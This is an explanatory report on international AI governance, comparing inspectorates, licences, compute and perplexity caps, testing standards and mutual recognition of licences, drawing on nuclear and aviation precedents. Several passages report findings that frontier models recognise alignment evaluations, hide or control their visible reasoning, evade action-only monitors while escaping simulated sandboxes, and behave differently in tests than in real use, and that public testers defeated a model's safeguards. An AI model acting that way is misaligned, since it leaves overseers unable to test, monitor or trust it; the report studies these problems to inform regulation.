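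A state can also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, notes that the protocol is voluntary, so the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections.

Inspectors report to the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 states. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) stresses that the agency itself can only supply information. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision, and they are the same five states that are allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

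Enforcement through the UN Security Council can take years. Opponents of Iran's government exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. The pressure eventually led to a deal under which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it two years later. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) compares this with a case from the similar body for chemical weapons, which suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons ban. Russia backed Syria, and the Security Council did not approve anything stronger.

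### An inspectorate for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted online in July 2025) proposes adapting this model in five phases. First, national AI safety institutes test a new generation of models. Second, they share data and methods through their international network. Third, governments use the AI summits to turn common practice into agreed safeguards. Fourth, a new International AI Agency starts to monitor compliance, at first by comparing companies' published promises with what independent testers find. Fifth, the agency tries out audits and inspections of the largest data centres.

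The institutes have made a start on the first two phases. The third depended on summits that have since turned towards investment.

The agency Belfield proposes would add an international check on individual companies and data centres, while national regulators would still issue any licences. It would also help spread the benefits of AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for atomic energy. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would penalise states that the agency had not found compliant by refusing to sell them advanced chips. Belfield does not address liability. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China.

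### Licences with a list of prohibitions

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* starts from licensing. It would turn each country's AI safety institute into an independent regulator that issues three licences:

- a training licence for developers, above 10^25 FLOP;
- a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers, above 10^17 operations a second;
- an application licence for anyone building on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the product adds no significant new capability.

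The compute threshold is so low that a data centre that just reached it would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would see many centres that could not train a frontier model alone in a reasonable time, which would make it harder to hide a large run by splitting it between centres.

These licences resemble the three in the IAIO sketch, but ControlAI also lists things that no licence could permit. Developers could not build AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, escapes its designated environment or improves other AI systems. They would also need a robust argument that a model would not use any dangerous capabilities it had. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and prosecute offenders.

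The ban on AI that improves AI would affect work the leading companies are already doing. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying the industry was close to fully automating AI research. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" that work through international coordination, a much milder request than a ban.

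ControlAI's brief describes national regulators but no international body above them. Miotti has since proposed that the United States and its allies start with bilateral agreements and work towards a worldwide prohibition. A British bill introduced on 8 September 2026 would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to champion such an agreement. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes an American bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, require federal approval before any advanced model's release, and set prison terms of up to 20 years. Each government would still be judging its own companies until an agreement included outside checks.

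### Agreements that cap development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, would replace most frontier licensing with a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

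The table shows how differently the four designs would treat a training run of a given size.

| Size of run (FLOP) | IAIO sketch | Belfield | ControlAI | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Free | Free | Free | Approval and monitoring |
| 3 × 10^24 | Licence | Free | Free | Banned |
| 3 × 10^25 | Licence | Free | Licence | Banned |
| 3 × 10^26 | Licence | Notification, later risk assessment and perhaps approval | Licence | Banned |

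Better algorithms would gradually weaken both a cap on computation and the IAIO's compute threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after five years what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is about 12 times the computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance. Researchers would have to give up work on frontier capabilities but could, for instance, keep existing models running. A government would find it much harder to accept inspectors who ask what its scientists are working on than inspectors who count chips.

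In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke asks how a cap should end. Governments will hesitate to sign if they see no way out, but an easy exit would defeat the cap's purpose. Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found none that specifies what must be achieved before the whole agreement lapses. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

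Finke compares possible conditions for raising the cap by how accurately they track the danger, how easily others can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states and whether they have a precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI has become safer. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident, and safety under the cap might not last without it.

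The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider started building one.

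A withdrawal clause also lets a government lawfully resume the race. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause, and North Korea invoked one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although many members do not recognise its departure.

Three Berkeley professors, writing in Mint in 2026, argue that a pause could last a decade or more if factories stopped making chips suitable for training and made only chips that run approved models. They concede that the pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips or enough patience in Washington and Beijing. It could also turn current developers into privileged monopolists.

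### Objections to copying the nuclear model

In 2023, Trager and colleagues considered an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency but preferred certification. They called referral to the Security Council "highly politicized" and thought AI would need faster responses. The United States and China could also each veto any Council penalty for their own violations.

Belfield's plan avoids this veto because states that make chips could stop exports without a Council vote. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper on access to AI models, suggests suspending a violator's certification first and referring only serious or repeated breaches to an enforcement body. Scher and colleagues' council would bypass the UN but would give its two founding members the same protection from each other. Changing the penalty can therefore speed up enforcement against most countries, but not against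 the two most important ones.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do not need to see how the leading powers build theirs. But the leading AI laboratories are the most important places to inspect, and an inspector could take their methods to a rival.

After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to use intelligence from governments. It protected this intelligence by limiting access to a few employees, having them sign nondisclosure agreements and punishing leaks. Trager and colleagues write that the same precautions could help with AI, but they expect leading states to withhold some information anyway.

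Belfield responds by proposing more limited inspections, in which inspectors could visit only the largest data centres and open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. This would protect most trade secrets, but inspectors would learn little about whether a properly declared model was dangerous. They would still depend on the judgement of national regulators, which the critics of certification distrust.

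Another objection is that AI is software, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that people can copy a trained model without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material. Belfield replies that training needs enormous, visible facilities, and that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. This answers the objection for models that nobody has trained yet, but not for a model that someone has already stolen.

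### Can shared standards govern military technology?

The IAIO would not cover military AI, and critics can argue that this exempts the projects most likely to be secret and reckless. Trade restrictions would not help much against such projects, since a military laboratory does not need foreign customers. Trager and colleagues do not claim that starting with civilian AI would be enough.

An article that Trager co-wrote a year later gives the critics more support. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) classify ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules (professional groups, states or international bodies) and by whether the rules apply to its development, spread or use. They find national standards, harmonised between like-minded states, promising for governing the use of AI. They think such standards work less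 well when states race for military advantage, because a government can gain by cutting corners. Standards are also hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and some laws exempt national security work. For example, a government may ban all research on biological weapons except its own work on countermeasures.

But the same article is almost as discouraging about inspections and caps. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers limiting development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The great powers already had nuclear weapons when they gave up biological ones, and the convention they signed had no provisions for verification. The Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

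The article finds a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, in which a few powers keep a technology and stop it spreading to others. For AI, that would leave the United States and China free to race each other. The article also discusses an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would develop the most advanced AI. Belfield sketches a version led by the United States and its allies. The article concludes that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

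### Worst cases, warnings and pass marks

Supporters of certification and supporters of a stronger authority disagree partly about how bad the worst case is. If it is a cyberattack on hospitals, it may be reasonable to accept regulators that sometimes fail in order to keep the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues are concerned about extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. To avoid extinction, Scher and colleagues would accept costs to industry, leaks of sensitive information, the loss of America's lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

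Supporters of a stronger authority also expect less warning before a disaster. Aviation, one of the models for the IAIO, has become safer partly by learning from crashes. Trager and colleagues report 41 civil accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. AI certification could improve in the same way if early accidents were small enough to learn from. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, rejects waiting for another warning shot.

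Any inspection system also has to catch a violator in time. If a secret project needs six months to produce a decisive model, inspectors need four to discover it, and governments need three to agree and respond, the response comes a month too late. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a higher cap shortens the time available, because the models it permits help a violator build the next one. This favours a low cap, which is also the hardest kind to negotiate.

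Finally, a licence is useful only if someone can write a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues think nobody can do this yet, because neither regulators nor an international standards body knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values. Even narrower tests are difficult. Finke describes a system whose safeguards nobody fully broke in 3,000 hours of testing. When its developers opened testing to the public, several people defeated the safeguards on all ten test questions within five days.

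A cap still requires such a test. Finke's organisation would have five years to write the conditions for raising the limit and, like a licensing regulator, would have to decide what counts as safe enough. The cap would give researchers more time to work that out, but people would miss any benefits stronger models might have brought in the meantime.

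## Are there technical standards ready to be made international?

Certificates, licences and caps all need a written rule about what a developer must do, and an international body would save years if it could start from an existing one. There are many, and they cover different things. A management standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for risk and what records staff keep. A test method specifies how to test a model so that two laboratories get the same result. A pass mark is the result a model must achieve.

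Corvane, the invented developer, could follow both a management standard and a test method and still release something dangerous. It might keep perfect records, run the exploit test as specified and find that C5 breaks into 40 of 100 simulated hospital networks. Without a pass mark, neither Corvane nor its regulator would know whether 40 is too many.

| | Management | Test method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
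| ISO/IEC 42001 | Detailed | None for particular dangers | Company decides |
| European standards under the AI Act | Risk and quality management for high-risk uses | Partly, for accuracy and robustness | Mostly left to the provider |
| EU code of practice | Detailed, for frontier models | General rules on rigour | Company decides in advance |
| US and UK institutes | Some guidance | Their main work | None published |
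| Companies' safety frameworks | Varies | Each company's own | Each company's own |

### What the existing texts require

The standards body ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. This standard is the easiest to use worldwide because companies in many countries already hold certificates. But it is meant equally for a bank with a credit-scoring tool and a frontier developer, and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

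The European standards will carry more legal weight, because a company that follows one the Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. These standards are for the Act's high-risk uses, not for frontier models as such.

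For frontier models, Europe relies on its code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, protect its models from theft and send the Commission a report on each model. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. The code comes closest to setting a pass mark where it requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk and decide beforehand which they will accept, but each company still chooses its own levels.

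The US and British institutes work mainly on test methods. The American one has drafted guidance on running automated benchmarks, and the British one publishes Inspect, free software that lets others rerun its tests. Both belong to an international network of such institutes, which Britain now coordinates. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Such differences would matter a great deal if a developer's right to sell depended on the score.

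### Where companies draw the line

*AI race needs a brake pedal*, a Korea Times commentary by Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, reports that nine of twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution. They have no common benchmark. Three of them published frameworks in 2025 with widely different thresholds even for one danger, AI that does AI research.

| Framework | Threshold for AI research |
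|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 ("AI R&D-4") | Can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (first automation level) | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

A model that could replace a junior researcher but not run a project would cross Anthropic's threshold, though probably not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's threshold is based on assistance, so a model might cross it without replacing anybody. Because these thresholds measure different things, a regulator could not average them into a single rule.

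Companies can also change their thresholds, and Miailhe writes that they do so for fear of losing their edge. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. A common international threshold would remove some of this pressure, because a company that kept to it would know its rivals had to do the same.

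### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for all developers "based on perplexity and other measurements" in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For instance, they might first need a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

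Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how good these predictions are on text that was not in the training data. If the passage has N tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

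log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss.

If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, the logarithms add up to −3.22, so the log-perplexity is 0.805 and the perplexity is 2.24. The model's average uncertainty is then the same as in a choice between 2.24 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the second token a probability of 0.5 and the others the same probabilities, log-perplexity would fall to 0.631 and perplexity to 1.88.

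On OpenAI's internal code, its main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Much of perplexity's appeal is that a regulator could set a limit without predicting the next danger. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

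Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve, and said that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks when used as a limit.

The most important drawback is that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for solving problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

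| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, though their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also objects that developers could cheat. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") summarises it, a company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model could be very capable yet assign a probability of zero to every token containing the letter Z, so a single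 Z in the test passage would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but there are probably subtler ones, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a new training method counts as cheating.

Kaplan argues that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its recent models with larger pretraining runs scored lower on an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates that comparison.

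Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining and wanted other measurements alongside it, so he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggested. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the company, and a delay before the company uses a new model to build the next one.

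Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Suppose two companies divide the same 1,000 bytes of text differently, one into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 and the other into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Their perplexities are 2.23 and 2.72, but both models have a total loss of 200, so they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives both the same score, about 0.29 in the usual unit of bits per byte. Microsoft has tried comparing its model directly with OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set. This was possible because Microsoft divides text in the same way as OpenAI and had its permission to use the set. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could easily build a shared test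 set. The third party would have to keep the text secret, or developers could train on it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose requirements for a limit on the computing power companies spend on improving AI, which also suit a limit on perplexity. Enforcing the limit should slow progress, the limit should withstand attempts to evade it, and experts should mostly agree on whether a company has crossed it. A perplexity limit meets the requirement for agreement best, at least with a shared test set and an honest developer. It is less resistant to evasion, and its effect on progress depends on the period. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had barely lower perplexity than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so a limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress between them. Pretraining has since improved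 quickly again, and a limit would now constrain developers.

Larsen and colleagues still favour such a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would allow more time and others could strengthen it later. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance suddenly when the limit ended. The sensible first step for an international body is to require disclosure. A regulator that receives every large developer's loss figures on a shared test set can at least see when progress speeds up, without having to treat a loss of 0.70 as safe and 0.69 as unsafe.

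### Can a test carry a pass-or-fail rule?

Tests of ability are the easier case. If a model writes a working exploit, it has the ability to do so, regardless of the test method. Failing the task is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since a better prompt or more time might have produced a different result.

Regulators also want to know how a model will behave when it could do harm, but even a clean test record gives only weak assurance. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials. A model that misbehaves 0.3% of the time would still pass every trial about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 is roughly 0.05. So the trials can't rule out a rate just under 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence, and that rate would mean almost 3,000 failures over a million real tasks. Even this assurance holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same in both.

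The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives reason to doubt that technical standards for testing frontier AI are ready to be made international. In its test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Examiners who read a model's reasoning to find out why it behaved well therefore have less evidence each year, and the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

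Models that suspect they are being tested can still behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluation is looking for. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A test may therefore rank two models correctly but give the wrong rate of misbehaviour for both. The ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between them, but checking a model against a pass mark requires an accurate rate.

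METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the same weakness inside a company. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

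If a model passes a test only because its ability is limited, the result no longer holds once that ability grows. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for METR, reports that ability is also getting harder to measure. The evidence supports letting regulators stop a model because it failed a test, but not clearing one only because it passed. Governments would still have to agree which failures are bad enough to stop a release.

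### Standards take years, models take months

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and it reviews each one at least every five years. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the AI Act standards. The first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began in October 2025, almost two and a half years after the Commission requested the standards. The code of practice took about nine months, partly because its drafters did not need the consent of national standards bodies.

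OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* names three new model families from 2026: GPT-5.5, released in April, GPT-5.6, released in July, and GPT-6, released at the start of September. GPT-6.2 followed in November. At that rate, a company would make about 15 more releases in the three years ISO needs for one standard. The gap may widen. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that a METR review found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

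Slow drafting does far more harm to standards for tests than to standards for management. A duty to keep incident records made sense in 2023 and still does, but a test can stop being useful as models improve. When researchers published MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, and scores then levelled off below about 93% because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A committee that had adopted MMLU in 2020 might have published its standard just as the exam stopped distinguishing between strong models.

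International shipping has a faster way to revise rules. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough states object, so the International Maritime Organization need not wait for each parliament to ratify them. An AI agreement could put lasting duties in its main text and the tests in an annex that members update the same way. Even yearly updates would lag behind the models, so the annex would also need an emergency procedure.

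### Wait for better measurement, or agree on less now?

The case for waiting is that a bad test can do more harm than no test. A dangerous model that passed would be allowed into every member's market, and its official approval would make buyers less careful. Companies would also build their work around the test and resist changing it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave a similar warning about lock-in, and the findings of METR and the British institute strengthen it.

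But waiting helps only if measurement catches up, and models currently seem to be improving faster than the tests. A government that insisted on a reliable measure of alignment before signing anything might never sign. Several useful rules don't require such a measure. States could agree on deadlines and a severity scale for incident reports, minimum security for model files, protection for whistleblowers, and access for outside evaluators to evidence that companies withhold from the public. METR's review shows the value of that access, since the unpublished examples changed METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

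Some of this work has begun. The Atlantic Council argues that countries can start on common reporting standards and shared evaluation methods today, regardless of wider politics. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards in September, which would start from comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is writing security standards for AI agents, and its list of projects grew from eight to 25 in a year. Countries that borrow from the World Bank sent 29 of the 42 national delegations to the responsible group's June meeting, so poorer states have more of a voice there than in the talks between leading developers.

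Miailhe cites the ozone treaties as a precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 established common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but set no limits on harmful chemicals. Seven weeks later, scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, and governments agreed on the binding Montreal Protocol a little over two years after that. Scientists could measure ozone directly, but AI may not provide such a clear signal. If a model hides what it can do, there might be no warning before an accident.

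That is a reason to agree on reporting and security first, because governments would rely on them to notice a warning. It is also a reason not to oversell the result. If the IAIO opened next year, it could check whether Corvane's government required a safety framework, outside evaluators, secure storage and prompt incident reports, and it could demand that regulators act on a failed test. It would have no sound basis for declaring C5 safe, and its certificate should not imply otherwise.

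## Could one state rely on another's licences?

When Corvane's home regulator licenses C5, foreign governments can accept the decision or repeat the work. Repeating the work takes time and exposes an unreleased model to more people, but accepting the decision means depending on officials whom those governments do not control.

### Three ways to share a licence

With a single global licence, Corvane would apply to one international body, whose decision would hold everywhere. The European Union does this regionally for many new medicines. The European Medicines Agency reviews the drug, and the European Commission's approval is valid in every member state. A single global licence would be simplest for a developer, but governments would have to give up the decision, and one mistaken approval would open every market at once.

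Under mutual recognition, governments keep their own licences and agree to accept each other's, even where their rules differ. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories. Each side has to study the other's regulator first, which becomes laborious in a large group. If twenty governments each studied the other nineteen, they would need 380 assessments.

Under the third arrangement, other states accept a home-state licence if the home state's rules meet an agreed minimum. An international body assesses each country once, so 20 countries need only 20 assessments. The IAIO comes closest to this model, although its members could still add stricter rules.

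### How aviation does it

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, is the best-known example of home-state licensing. The country that registers an aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly and licenses its crew. Other members must recognise these certificates and licences if they were issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards. A French crew can therefore fly a French airliner to Tokyo without taking a Japanese exam. ICAO issues no licences. Trager and colleagues note that China's aviation law accepts foreign certificates on the same condition, so even rivals rely on each other's regulators.

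Governments have kept some means of checking for themselves. ICAO audits each country's oversight, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign regulators itself and can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short. Governments can also respond to a particular danger. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had just left the airport crashed in the Sinai desert.

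New aircraft designs also need a type certificate, which the manufacturer's home regulator issues after examining the design. Other regulators then validate the certificate. They usually do a lighter review because they trust the first one, and few of them have the resources to repeat it in full.

### The 737 MAX

That trust failed in March 2019. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled, and had added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

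China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU's regulator followed on 12 March. The FAA, the regulator in the United States, where the aircraft was designed, still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. It issued its own order on 13 March, two days after China's.

The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A review panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Congress tightened the rules on such delegation in December 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Europe's regulator also began to examine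 the safety-critical parts of new American designs more closely.

The wider system survived because regulators stopped relying on that one certificate while still recognising thousands of others. An AI regime would likewise need a way to suspend a single model's licence. The 2023 proposal provides only for certifying whole states, so a finding against C5 would have no effect until a member acted alone or Corvane's entire country lost its certificate.

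The case also shows a weakness in judging a regulator by its laws and staff. The FAA was among the world's most respected regulators and would probably have passed such an audit in 2018. Its mistake concerned one system in one aircraft, and foreign regulators could have caught it only by examining the design. AI regulators may depend even more on the companies they supervise, since developers know their models best and run most of the tests. A state that accepts a foreign licence should therefore be able to see the evidence behind it and repeat the most important tests.

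### One model under three thresholds

Regulators can recognise each other's licences only if they license the same models. Most proposals use training compute to decide which models need a licence. Suppose C5 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 1.5 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | C5's position | What Corvane must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO sketch, 2023 | 10^24 | 30 times above | Get a licence to develop and deploy |
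| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3 times above | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Less than a third of it | Nothing under this law, unless another of its models qualifies |

*Article 51* of the EU Act only creates a presumption that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models below it. California counts the compute used for later modifications as well as for the original training run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Corvane could therefore bring C5 under the Californian law by training it for another 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Until then, California would probably have no file on C5 to give a European official who asked for one.

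### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Ho puts an 80% probability on a figure between 2 and 50. If the yearly factor is *g*, a developer can match C5 with a run below a threshold *T* after

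log(3 × 10^25 / *T*) / log *g* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until a model as able as C5 falls below 10^25 | Until it falls below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19 months | 4.9 years |
| 10 times | 6 months | 18 months |
| 50 times | 3 months | 10 months |

On the central estimate, a model that matches C5 would fall outside the EU's presumption within half a year. Even at the slowest rate in the table, this would happen before ISO could finish a typical standard.

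Other estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7 times a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be far higher, though its estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability. According to Ho, nobody can settle the matter yet because companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks quickly become too easy, and the estimates do not fully capture improvements made after pretraining.

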